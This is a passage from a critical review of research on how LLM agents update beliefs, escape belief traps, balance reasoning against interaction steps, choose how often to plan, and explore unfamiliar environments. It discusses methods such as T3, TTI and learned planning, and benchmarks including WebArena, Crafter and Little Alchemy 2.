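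The paper adds that without correction an agent will inevitably enter the trap, and may do so quickly. This assumes that even a perfect reasoner remains very uncertain until the agent enters the trap. In the example, the perfect reasoner would have to assign the true answer a probability below 0.003%, whereas with four boxes it starts at 25%. The theorem is best read as a description of how a trap could work, and experiments are needed to find out whether agents fall into one.

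### Do update errors grow?

Zou and colleagues tested the growth assumption on a task in which the agent has to learn a simulated user's taste in films. The user weighs several attributes of each film, and the agent can't see the weights. On each turn the agent asks which of two films the user prefers and states its current estimate of the weights. They collected more than 150,000 updates from Qwen2.5 models and used the squared distance between the estimated and true weights in place of Ψ. For comparison, they computed the update a standard statistical formula would have made after each answer.

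A line fitted through the model's better updates at each distance (the tenth percentile of the gap) slopes upwards, as the assumption requires. The slope is 0.10 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 32 billion. But the smaller model's line stays below zero up to a distance of about 31, so it doesn't imply that the model does worse than the formula at those distances. The formula is also only a rough stand-in for Bayes' rule, because it treats yes-or-no answers as if they were numerical measurements.

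The slopes also conflict with one of the paper's explanations. In other experiments, the smallest model benefited least from the team's training method. The paper suggests this is because weaker models have a steeper slope and fall into traps sooner. But here the larger model had the steeper slope, although the two fits cover different ranges of distance.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) independently supports the view that models get worse at updating their beliefs during a run. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, the models' beliefs became less coherent over extended interactions and changed too little in response to new information, even though the prompts were short. The paper doesn't link this decline to how far the beliefs were from the truth.

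### How a wasted ending could spoil training

A trap might also do harm during training. Reinforcement learning has to work out which actions in a run deserve credit for the result. PPO, a widely used method, trains a value function V alongside the agent, which predicts the final reward from the run so far. It then estimates the advantage of an action by adding up the changes in this prediction from that action onwards:

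Âₜ = Σⱼ (γλ)ʲ δₜ₊ⱼ, where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, which is zero until the end, and γ and λ are factors of at most 1 that give later changes less weight. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a good question raises the predicted chance of success from 25% to 40%. The agent then gets stuck and repeats useless questions until the prediction falls to 10%. With γ and λ equal to 1, the good question's advantage is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, so training makes the agent less likely to ask it. If the run had stopped right after that question, the advantage would have been +0.15.

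The paper's second theorem tries to say when this reversal must happen. Without discounting, its condition is

κρL > Δ.

Δ is the number of turns between the good action and the trap, and L is the number of turns spent in the trap. On each turn in the trap, the agent's belief in the truth falls by at least ρ on average, and V falls by at least κ times as much, so the total expected fall in V is at least κρL. The proof in the appendix takes V to lie between 0 and 1, so the total fall, and therefore κρL, can't exceed 1. Since Δ is at least 1 for any action before the trap, κρL can't exceed Δ. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only shrinks the contribution of later turns.

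The condition fails because the proof allows V to rise by a full point on every turn before the trap, which is impossible for a prediction confined to that range. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the reversal can still happen, as it does in the example. But the example also depends on a poor value function. An accurate one would account for the agent getting stuck, so V would drop at once, with no steady decline afterwards.

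Zou and colleagues also measured the effect in an agent trained with PPO, averaging the advantages of the first 500 tokens across its failed runs. The average was negative, more so when the agent was allowed more turns and less so when they cut runs off early. They read this as confirmation of the theorem. However, their PPO setup used γ = λ = 1, which makes the intermediate predictions cancel, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value function's prediction at that token. The final reward of a failed run is zero. If the measurement used the same setting, any early token in a failed run would have a negative advantage whenever the value function predicted some chance of success, whether or not the agent was ever trapped. The improvement from cutting runs off is better evidence, but cutting them off may also change which runs count as failures.

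### Cutting off stalled runs

Zou and colleagues used this theory to build T3 ("truncating belief-trapped trajectories"), a training method that cuts a trajectory short once the agent seems to have stopped learning about the hidden state. Nobody can observe Ψ directly in a language model, so each task needs its own sign that the agent has stopped learning. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO and with two methods that have no value function, GRPO and GSPO, which compare each trajectory's reward with those of other trajectories on the same problem. The table gives the scores without and with T3.

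| Task | T3 ends the run when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hidden logic circuits | no candidate drops out for 3 turns | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a strange story through yes-or-no questions | the answer is "unknown" 5 times in a row | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Guess a number from feedback on its digits | a guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
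| Estimate a user's taste in films | the estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film to that user | same rule | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

Scores on the story puzzles measure word overlap with the correct explanation, and scores on the other tasks are the share of problems solved. The abstract reports gains of up to 30 points, although the largest gain in the results is 41.0 points. The abstract's figure of up to 34% fewer tokens comes from PPO on the circuit task, where training with T3 reached the same reward with 66.4% of the tokens.

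Some of these gains are large, but the smaller ones may be noise, as three of the tasks have only 300 test problems and the story task has 100. On film recommendations, all three methods without T3 scored below the untrained model's 27.7, so part of the gain from adding T3 only reverses that loss.

It is unclear how much of T3's benefit comes from escaping traps. On the circuit task, ending runs at random with a 10% probability at each step raised PPO's score from 61.7 to 69.0, nearly half of T3's gain. Shorter runs therefore seem to help in themselves, but only up to a point, since a 50% probability lowered the score to 13.2. The theorem about advantages can't explain the largest gains, which came with GRPO and GSPO, because neither has a value function that a trap could distort. Both methods give every token in a run the same credit, so removing a useless ending at least keeps training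 from reinforcing it when the run succeeds by luck.

T3 also adds information to the training, because a program tracks the remaining candidates and the film tasks use the user's true preferences. If a run that T3 cuts off earns no reward, the agent learns to avoid whatever triggers the cut, much as it would with an explicit penalty. Access to the truth isn't essential, though. For the preference task, Zou and colleagues tried a rule that ended a run when the agent's estimate stopped changing. It scored 50.7 with the best of three thresholds, compared with 49.0 for the rule that used the truth.

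A poorly chosen rule for ending runs could discourage good exploration. Suppose a secret number has three different digits from 1 to 5, and the feedback so far leaves only 123, 124 and 125 as candidates. If the agent guesses 123 and is wrong, the other two remain. T3 would end the run at a guess of 413, which can't be right but would reveal the answer because its feedback differs for each of the three candidates.

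*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* describes a related training failure. Agents rewarded only for final outcomes can fail both to ask questions that bring useful feedback and to learn from the feedback they get. The paper treats choosing actions and tracking beliefs as coupled abilities. The two failures might reinforce each other, because an agent that learns nothing from good questions has little reason to ask them.

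### From fixed puzzles to changing worlds

Applying Zou and colleagues' theory to text games is an extrapolation, because all five of their tasks are question-and-answer puzzles of 5 to 15 turns in which the hidden state never changes. In a text game, an agent's own actions change the state, so a perfect reasoner must also predict the effect of each action, a step of the Bayesian update that the theory leaves out. Mistakes may also be more obvious in a game than in a puzzle, for instance when a door doesn't open.

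*Seeing Isn't Believing* provides the closest evidence from a game. It examined 100 cases in ALFWorld where an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. In one example, an agent that had just seen a knife on a table still planned to look for a knife. The researchers asked the agent about the relevant fact at three moments. Before acting, the agent showed no clear belief either way. After acting but before seeing the result, it held a strong false belief. Seeing the result weakened this belief slightly, but the agent's answers still favoured it. The researchers call this belief inertia.

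When the researchers added a description of the true state to the context, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers conclude that the failure to update was the main obstacle. But the description may also have included facts the agents had never observed, which could have helped on their own. The researchers also selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, and they checked the belief only once afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long such beliefs last.

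*KEEPER* (2026) follows false claims over a longer stretch, in an agent that rewrites a text summary of its situation as it goes. In one run, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, even after several more observations of an empty pot. The error about the room later came back. This is a single selected run, but it is a problem for any account that reduces a belief to one number, because the same update corrected one claim and kept another, and the correction didn't last.

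A false record can be enough to produce a bad action. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built agents that kept an explicit record of the world's state. On each step, one model call chose an action based on the record, and another updated the record using the result. The tasks involved moving objects between rooms, finding a way through locked doors, and calling tools in the right order. As the tasks grew, success fell sharply within a narrow range of difficulty. In failed runs near that range, the record became unreliable before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of cases, and in the rest both happened on the same step.

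The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, neither of which is a leading model in 2026. The two-step lead depends on how the study defined an unreliable record, which was one whose average accuracy over a window of recent steps had fallen below one half. The analysis covers only runs that collapsed, so it can't show how often an agent with an unreliable record recovers.

### How often agents leave false beliefs

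Recovery is one of the subjects of Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a preprint from September 2026 for a conference the following year. They neither question the agent nor examine its activations. Instead, a fixed rule for each benchmark reads the log of a run and works out what state the agent's behaviour implies. In ALFWorld this covers the agent's progress, its beliefs about the room and its inventory, its uncertainty about objects, the observations it retains and its next sub-goal. A second rule derives the correct state from the game's own log. The error at step t is

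eₜ = √(Σₖ ωₖ ‖zₖ − zₖ*‖²),

where zₖ is one component of the implied state, zₖ* its correct value and ωₖ its weight.

This lets researchers follow errors through an entire run, but the measurements are hard to check because an error in the rule for reading the log looks the same as an error by the agent. The preprint also doesn't name the models tested or report the weights.

Song and Cai found that errors cluster in time. They compared streaks of high error in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop with the streaks that two simple processes would produce. In the first process, every step has the same chance of error regardless of earlier steps. If that chance were 20%, streaks would average 1.25 steps. The real streaks were more clustered, with more large bursts. The second process, in which the chance of error depends on whether the previous step was wrong, fit the data better.

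That result is consistent with persistent beliefs, but it is weak evidence on whether one mistake causes another. An agent that wrongly believes an order has shipped stays wrong until something corrects it, so errors would come in streaks even if each new mistake were independent of the last. Early trouble also predicted failure poorly. Measurements from early in a run ranked a run that later failed above one that didn't 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

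False beliefs may persist partly because they often cause no visible problem, as when the agent that had no key went to fetch a lamp. In airline booking tasks, Song and Cai scored each action as 1 if it was valid and 0 if it wasn't, then subtracted the accuracy of the implied state. The difference was 0.62 to 0.68, so many actions were valid although the state behind them was badly wrong, and the agent got no error message to prompt a correction. The difference was 0.86 for intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. However, the correct state in GAIA comes from the final answer, so an agent that is only partway through its research may appear wrong.

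The most direct test of whether false beliefs trap an agent comes from ALFWorld. In their preprint, Song and Cai report a 0.97 probability of leaving a wrong belief state and a 0.82 probability of leaving a successful one. If wrong beliefs were an absorbing trap, the probability of leaving them would be close to zero. Song and Cai conclude that wrong beliefs are "shallow" and recoverable, and their figures count against the idea that ordinary mistakes trap an agent permanently. But correct beliefs hardly last longer, which suggests that the agent's beliefs are unstable more than that it reliably recovers from mistakes.

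The meaning of these rates depends on the period over which an escape is counted, which the preprint doesn't give. If they apply to single steps, an agent would be wrong about 46% of the time but almost never twice in a row. This pattern would be the opposite of the streaks in the shop tasks, and it could also come from a noisy scoring rule that switches between "right" and "wrong" while the agent's belief stays the same. If the rates apply to whole runs, a wrong belief could last for dozens of steps and still count as escaped.

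Neither interpretation rules out the traps Zou and colleagues describe. Their theory predicts a trap only for beliefs far from the truth. Most of the wrong states in ALFWorld may be minor errors, such as a mistaken inventory, that the next observation corrects. The remaining 3% could include a few runs that are stuck. The 100 cases in *Seeing Isn't Believing* are also compatible with this, because an agent that keeps a false belief after one contradicting observation may still drop it after a second or third.

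## How much to think, how often to plan and how long to act

To drop a false belief, an agent must obtain evidence against it, which takes interaction steps, and take that evidence into account, which takes reasoning. Both use the same limited supply of tokens, time and context space. Developers therefore have to decide how long an agent should reason before acting, how often it should replan, and how many steps it should take before stopping. In experiments so far, a little reasoning usually helps, but adding more soon brings no further benefit, and the best amount varies with the task and the model.

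### Longer thoughts or more steps

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum, a code host and a map. *Thinking vs. Doing* (June 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 randomly chosen WebArena tasks. Most WebArena tasks take about 6 steps, and the agent could use up to 30. It solved 14.8% of the tasks when it had to choose each action directly, and 23.8% when it wrote a short reasoning trace before each action. A longer prompt that also asked for a checklist of subtasks, a check of earlier inputs and a comparison of possible actions brought no further gain (23.3%).

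The researchers then tried three ways of spending more tokens:

- Checking again: when the agent declares the task finished, the harness asks it to pause, look at the page and reconsider. It can do this several times.
- Forced thinking: after a reasoning trace, the harness adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper", up to four times per step.
- Voting: the harness samples three, five or seven actions at each step and carries out the most common one.

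Checking again gave the most success for the tokens used. It raised the success rate to at least 28%, while forced thinking levelled off near 26% and voting gained the least and used the most tokens. According to the paper, this is because only the extra steps taken when checking again bring in new information. Checking again changed the agent's action about 25% of the time, while forced thinking changed it just 15% of the time, and most of those changes only reordered subtasks.

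The explanation is plausible, but the measurements are too coarse to establish it. On 62 tasks, the gap between 28% and 26% is about one task. When the researchers applied each method only once, checking again scored 26.1%, voting 25.0% and forced thinking 24.8%, a spread of less than one task. The paper also reports that the gains don't add up when methods are combined, but this was true only of the combination with forced thinking. Checking again plus voting scored 27.4%, which is exactly the baseline plus their separate gains.

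Checking again also involves thinking, but it makes the agent reconsider just before a wrong answer becomes final, while forced thinking spreads the effort over every step, including the easy ones. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had only found an address on the page, then realised on reflection, without a new observation, that it had to change the address. The harness showed the agent only its three latest observations, so more steps may also have helped by letting it go back to a page and recover information that the harness had dropped.

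Repeated checking sometimes led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A prompt to reconsider gives the agent no evidence about whether its first answer was right. These replacements may be why success fell on the map tasks. Overall success declined again when the agent had to check too many times.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, tested the same idea on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, at a fixed token budget. The gains from longer reasoning levelled off. The gains from sampling many programs also levelled off, at 86.7% (13 tasks), even though the test suite picked the best program. Agents that ran the tests and revised their programs did better, and one design solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs, though that is again a gap of only two tasks. These agents also got their feedback from the tests used for scoring, so they saw the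 cases they had to pass.

Li and Shi's more useful result is that an extra step helps only if its feedback can reveal the error. Test results helped the model repair faulty behaviour, but warnings from a linter, which inspects only the source text, did not. A model that reviewed slides from screenshots made their layout worse, because a screenshot can cut off the faulty part.

### Letting training runs grow longer

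Prompting can make an agent check its answer at the end of a task but does little to make it explore partway through. *Thinking vs. Doing* therefore uses a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an evaluator picks out the successful runs, and training makes every action in those runs more likely. This works less well for long runs, because if an agent reaches its goal with 5 useful actions and 15 wasted ones, training reinforces all 20.

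The effect showed when the researchers trained with fixed limits on run length. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and in tests that allowed 30 steps it often stopped too early. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly, and at first it picked up habits such as going back or trying random links. The researchers' method, TTI (short for test-time interaction), starts with short runs and raises the limit h in each round i of training. Xi and colleagues lengthen runs in a similar way in AgentGym-RL. TTI has two possible schedules:

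hᵢ = min(h_min + i, h_max) or hᵢ = min(h_min · i, h_max)

With h_min = 10 and h_max = 30, the second schedule reaches 30 steps in the third round. After ten rounds it scored 32.25% on the 62 tasks, against 29.50% for the first. But the first schedule adds only one step per round, so it never got much beyond 20 steps. Its lower score may be due to the shorter runs rather than the slower increase.

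The larger experiments used thousands of synthetic training tasks, and a second Gemma model judged success. The researchers tested the agents on all 812 WebArena tasks and on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on real websites.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Runs of up to 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Runs of up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
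| TTI, from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a 30-step limit from the start left the agent worse on WebVoyager than no training at all, so a higher limit alone cannot explain TTI's lead. As TTI raised the limit, the agent went back and started new searches more often, and its reasoning at each step got shorter. In one task, it had to find a recipe with enough reviews. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it found and claimed to remember seeing one with 613 ratings. Later in training, it returned to the list to look for a recipe with enough reviews.

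More exploration didn't help everywhere. The TTI agent solved 45.2% of tasks on GitHub and 48.3% on Amazon, while the agent trained with 10 steps solved 70.9% and 74.1%. The TTI agent tended to leave for a search engine when it could have used the site's own filters. The paper attributes this to the base model's strong prior knowledge of these sites. However, the untrained agent scored 54.8% on GitHub and 32.3% on Amazon, both below its overall average. With about 33 tasks per site, some of these differences may be chance.

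Allowing an agent more steps does not stop it from ignoring what it has already found. When asked for a repository from 2022, the TTI agent noted that its candidate dated from 2021 but submitted it anyway.

An agent trained on long runs also needs long runs at test time to do well. *ASTER* (2026) trained models that call tools as they reason, with a limit of either 10 or 50 calls per run. When 256 calls were available at test time, the model trained with the 50-call limit scored 83.0%, compared with 77.7% for the model trained with the 10-call limit. When only 2 calls were available, the 50-call model scored 32.3% and the 10-call model 51.5%.

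### When a new plan is worth its cost

A plan can guide many later actions, so an agent doesn't have to think equally hard at every step. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, preprint September 2025, revised February 2026) treats when to plan as a decision for the agent. It splits each step into three parts. The agent first decides whether to write a new plan. It then either writes a plan pₜ based on its context cₜ or keeps the old plan pₜ₋₁. Finally, it chooses an action guided by the current plan. One model does all this in a single output, which starts with either a marked plan or the action.

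The benefit of planning, which Paglieri and colleagues call the planning advantage, is

A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)].

V is the future reward that the agent can expect under a given plan, and E averages over the new plans it might write. The agent should plan when this benefit exceeds the cost:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens grows with the length of the plan. C_latency is the cost of the time it takes to write, which is zero in a turn-based game because the game waits. C_noise is the cost of instability:

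C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. An agent that keeps replacing one mediocre plan with another may start toward a tree, turn back for water, and reach neither.

Planning too rarely also causes problems, because plans go out of date. Paglieri and colleagues call this plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones, and any plan does so faster when the environment changes unpredictably.

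Suppose an agent that plans every n steps loses 0.2/n to instability and 0.015(n − 1) to working from a stale plan. These numbers are invented to show how the two losses combine.

| Steps between plans (n) | Instability | Stale plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.105 | 0.130 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.225 | 0.238 |

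Planning every four steps gives the lowest total loss of these options. If better plans cut the loss from instability to 0.05/n, the totals for n = 1, 2 and 4 would be 0.050, 0.040 and 0.058, and the agent should plan every two steps. If those plans also stayed useful four times as long, cutting the loss from outdated plans to a quarter, planning every four steps would again be best. The best interval for one model is therefore a poor guide for a stronger one.

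Paglieri and colleagues don't measure Q, k or the planning advantage. C_noise stands for whatever makes frequent planning hurt performance, and only experiments can show that frequent planning does hurt it.

### Planning frequency in two games

The first test used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, without any extra training. The model played Crafter 100 times at each planning frequency, each time with a different random seed.

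| Llama-3.3-70B plans | Crafter score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The agent that planned at every step wrote 69 times as many tokens as the one that never planned and scored almost the same. Planning every four steps gave the best score, but the advantage was small. If the score is the share of Crafter's 22 achievements, it beat planning at every step by about two thirds of one achievement per game. It is much clearer that planning at every step wasted tokens than that it hurt performance.

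The second game, Partially Observable Graph Search, isolates exploration. The agent moves through a network of points towards a target, seeing only the connections near it, and has to revise its route when it meets a dead end. Agents that planned at intermediate frequencies did best here too. Those that planned at every step returned more often than the others to the point they had occupied two steps before, which Paglieri and colleagues take as a sign of instability.

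Backtracking is an imperfect sign of instability. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, even though their instability cost in the formula is zero because f is zero. The measure is also a count, so agents that fail to find the target have more chances to backtrack because they wander for longer. Some of the backtracking may therefore result from failure rather than cause it.

The paper suggests that frequent planning may also lengthen the context and dilute the model's attention. That is unlikely to matter much here, because the harness deleted the old plan whenever the agent wrote a new one. The deletion may have contributed to instability, since the agent lost anything useful in the old plan that it didn't copy into the new one.

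Paglieri and colleagues repeated the test with two other models and added three TextWorld tasks. They report a best frequency between the extremes as a consistent trend, but the details are less tidy:

- Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse with more planning in both Crafter and TextWorld, and never planning hurt it less than it hurt the 70B model.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.
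- In graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with one plan near the start, than with frequent plans.
- In TextWorld, planning brought only moderate gains, and the results were noisy.

Planning at every step did poorly in most of these cases, and agents sometimes did best with hardly any planning. This seems at odds with WebArena, where reasoning before every action raised success from 14.8% to 23.8% and the prompt also recommended writing a plan. Plan drift may explain the difference. A click in WebArena can load a new page, while a step in Crafter moves the player one square across much the same landscape, so a plan stays useful for longer in Crafter.

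Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, also found that the effect of extra reasoning depends on the task. In four small games, they had models review their past moves and simulate up to three future ones at every step. In a game with two slot machines, where the player only needs to try both and keep count, this lowered the median score of all four models. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with no hidden information where looking ahead is useful, it helped Llama3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B but not the two larger models. Results varied widely over three runs. Mistral-Nemo-12B, for example, scored from 10 to 33 at rock-paper-scissors.

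An agent can follow one plan for much longer when a task has few surprises. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares planning one step at a time with planning the whole task in advance and replanning only when necessary. On well-defined tasks that involved calling tools to work with data, the two approaches were equally accurate, and planning in advance used fewer tokens.

### An agent that learns when to plan

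Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to time its plans. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter runs by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then trained it with PPO as it played the game itself. For comparison, they trained another agent, which never planned, on the same runs with the plans removed.

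| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

After both stages of training, the planning agent scored about the same as the best untrained 70B agent (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But only the smaller model had trained on the game, so it is fairer to compare it with the 8B agent that had both stages of training but no plans, which scored 0.298.

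Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of planning, because both agents copied actions from a teacher that had planned, but only one of them saw the plans that explained those actions. An agent trained to imitate a teacher that never planned would be a better baseline.

Without the imitation stage, planning made the agent worse. The planning agent wrote more than 10,000 tokens per game and scored 0.210, compared with 0.274 for its non-planning counterpart. Reinforcement learning alone evidently doesn't teach a model to plan well.

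The habits it does learn are fragile. Early penalties for excessive planning led agents to give up planning, so the team removed the penalties. PPO includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. In a test with this term at its weakest setting, the agent tended to plan once at the start of the game and never again. The paper lists the same setting for its main training, but the test also left out a gradual warm-up of the learning rate.

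The fully trained agent planned much less often than suited the 70B model, with a median of 14 steps between plans. It completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41% for good reason, according to GPT-5 mini, which was used as a judge. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised plan length in a separate experiment, the agent made fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the model had absorbed the planning into its weights. If so, written plans may matter most while the agent is still learning.

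No agent finished Crafter on its own. When a person wrote the plans, the trained agent finished the game by collecting a diamond, after about 20 attempts, so it could carry out better plans than it wrote. In one of its failures, it had a sound plan to craft an item but never checked that it had access to the furnace it needed. Planning more often would not have corrected its false belief that a furnace was available.

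### Skipping thoughts at some turns

Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Omit*, tested which thoughts an agent could do without. They ran Qwen3-8B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where thoughts made up 45.1% of the tokens, observations 52.2% and actions 2.7%. For each turn from 1 to 12, they deleted that turn's thought and let the agent continue to the end of the task.

Deleting a thought from the middle of a run saved tokens without lowering accuracy, and sometimes raised it. Deleting one from the first turn or the last turns did harm. The first thought often contains the plan, and when a late thought was missing, the agent wrote more text to recover what it had lost. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that Kimi-K3 solved fewer tasks when they deleted all of its reasoning, since an agent may need some of its thoughts much more than others.

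However, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeds on only 6.9% of WebShop tasks, or about 14 of the 200 in the test. An apparent gain at one turn may reflect a difference of only a few tasks, and with 12 turns to compare, some would show gains by chance.

Ning and colleagues then trained the model to leave out thoughts and old observations by itself. They first showed it examples of harmless omissions, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

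r = 0.8 · R_task + 0.2 · R_omit.

R_task rewards success. R_omit is the share of tokens saved and counts only if the agent succeeds, so the agent gets no reward for thinking less if it fails.

| Environment | Success before | Success after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 6.9% | 23.6% | 16,741 | 8,764 |
| TextCraft | 55.0% | 87.0% | 19,587 | 7,328 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | 60.8% | 84.4% | 19,162 | 6,643 |
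| ScienceWorld | 2.5% | 18.5% | 17,052 | 9,643 |

The trained agent omitted material at three or four turns per run, mostly between turns 3 and 10. The table shows that an agent can skip material and still do well, but not that skipping improved its performance. Its training on these kinds of task would probably have raised its success anyway, and the omissions include observations as well as thoughts. Thinking is easy to reduce in TextCraft, because the prompt contains the recipes and a good first plan can determine most of the later steps. In ScienceWorld, the limit of 10 turns may have kept scores low however the agent reasoned, since the reference solutions are much longer on average.

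*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) similarly advises people who build agents to reserve reasoning for steps that involve planning, calculation, programming or verification, and to leave it out of retrieval, formatting and routine tool calls. It also suggests multiplying the number of reasoning steps by the expected length of each trace. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 200 steps produces 200,000 tokens. Unless the harness removes them, these tokens leave less room in the context for observations.

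### Reasoning effort in newer models

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models at several levels of reasoning effort on tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It used 50 tasks from OSWorld, an established benchmark, and 52 from its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0.

More thinking sometimes reduced the number of steps an agent took. On OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low effort and 57.6% at medium effort. At medium effort it wrote more tokens (4,125 against 1,598) but took fewer steps on average (32.5 against 56.0) and finished sooner (268 seconds against 492). At low effort it often repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations, so it didn't use the feedback from those extra steps. Better reasoning can make some steps unnecessary, which a budget that trades reasoning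 against steps one for one doesn't account for.

For stronger models, the value of extra effort depended on how hard the tasks were. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. On OSWorld 2.0, its score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 59.9% at medium, while high effort added another 0.2 points and cost 72% more than medium. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% on OSWorld 2.0 at high effort and 76.9% at the next setting up, a difference of about one task out of 52, and the higher setting took 35% longer.

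Faster steps weren't always better either. The usual software takes two or three seconds to return a screenshot after an action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that takes 28 milliseconds or less, and found that agents could end up slower overall. A screenshot taken too early can make a successful action look like a failure. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog but received a screenshot from before the dialog had appeared, so it needed a second screenshot.

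Effort settings give only rough control over how much a model thinks. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) notes that Claude's thinking budget only caps the length of its reasoning, and that outside researchers can't measure the actual length because Anthropic returns only a summary.

These settings also change how much a model thinks at a step, which is separate from how often it should write a new plan. The newest model Paglieri and colleagues used to test planning frequency is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. There seems to be no comparable test of a 2026 frontier model, and a model that writes better plans may do best at quite a different interval.

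## Exploring too little

An agent with plenty of steps left may still not use them to learn how its environment works. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature exploitation, meaning that the agent acts on what it learned in training before it has gathered enough information about its current environment. Models from 2024 to 2026 show this pattern, but not always for the same reason. Older and smaller models often explore badly even when exploring is their whole task. Some newer models explore well when asked to, but newer agents still tend to stop exploring once they find something that partly works.

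### Settling on an early answer

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that are unfamiliar or contradict ordinary knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices has no reason to try stealing.

Early results can mislead an agent too. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two peers to delegate to in each of 50 rounds, and one peer was better. Over 30 runs, the agents typically settled on a peer within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours rarely tried options mostly settled on the better peer and still tried the other occasionally.

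Suppose an agent has 50 rounds to choose between two peers, one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 50%, and it tries each once. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that only the worse peer succeeds. If the agent then keeps that peer for the other 48 rounds, it loses about 10 successes on average. Trying the worse peer five more times would lose only one on average.

An agent can also rule out too much after an early failure. In a gem-making game, Li and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 5 that revised its own instructions between attempts. After one combination of ingredients failed, the agent added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

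### Little Alchemy 2

The main evidence from crafting games comes from *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), a preprint that tested models on Little Alchemy 2. The game has 720 elements, which form 259,560 possible pairs if an element can combine with itself. Only 3,452 of these pairs (1.3%) produce anything. All ten pairs of the four starting elements work, but success becomes rarer as the player's collection grows. Each model had 500 attempts and saw the rules, its current elements and the results of its past attempts. The human results came from 29,493 players.

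| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The three models without special training in reasoning did significantly worse than people, and both reasoning models did significantly better. The human average probably understates what people could find in 500 attempts, because players made 159 attempts on average and 90% stopped before 500. So the weaker models fell behind people despite having more attempts, and o1's lead would probably shrink if people had to keep playing.

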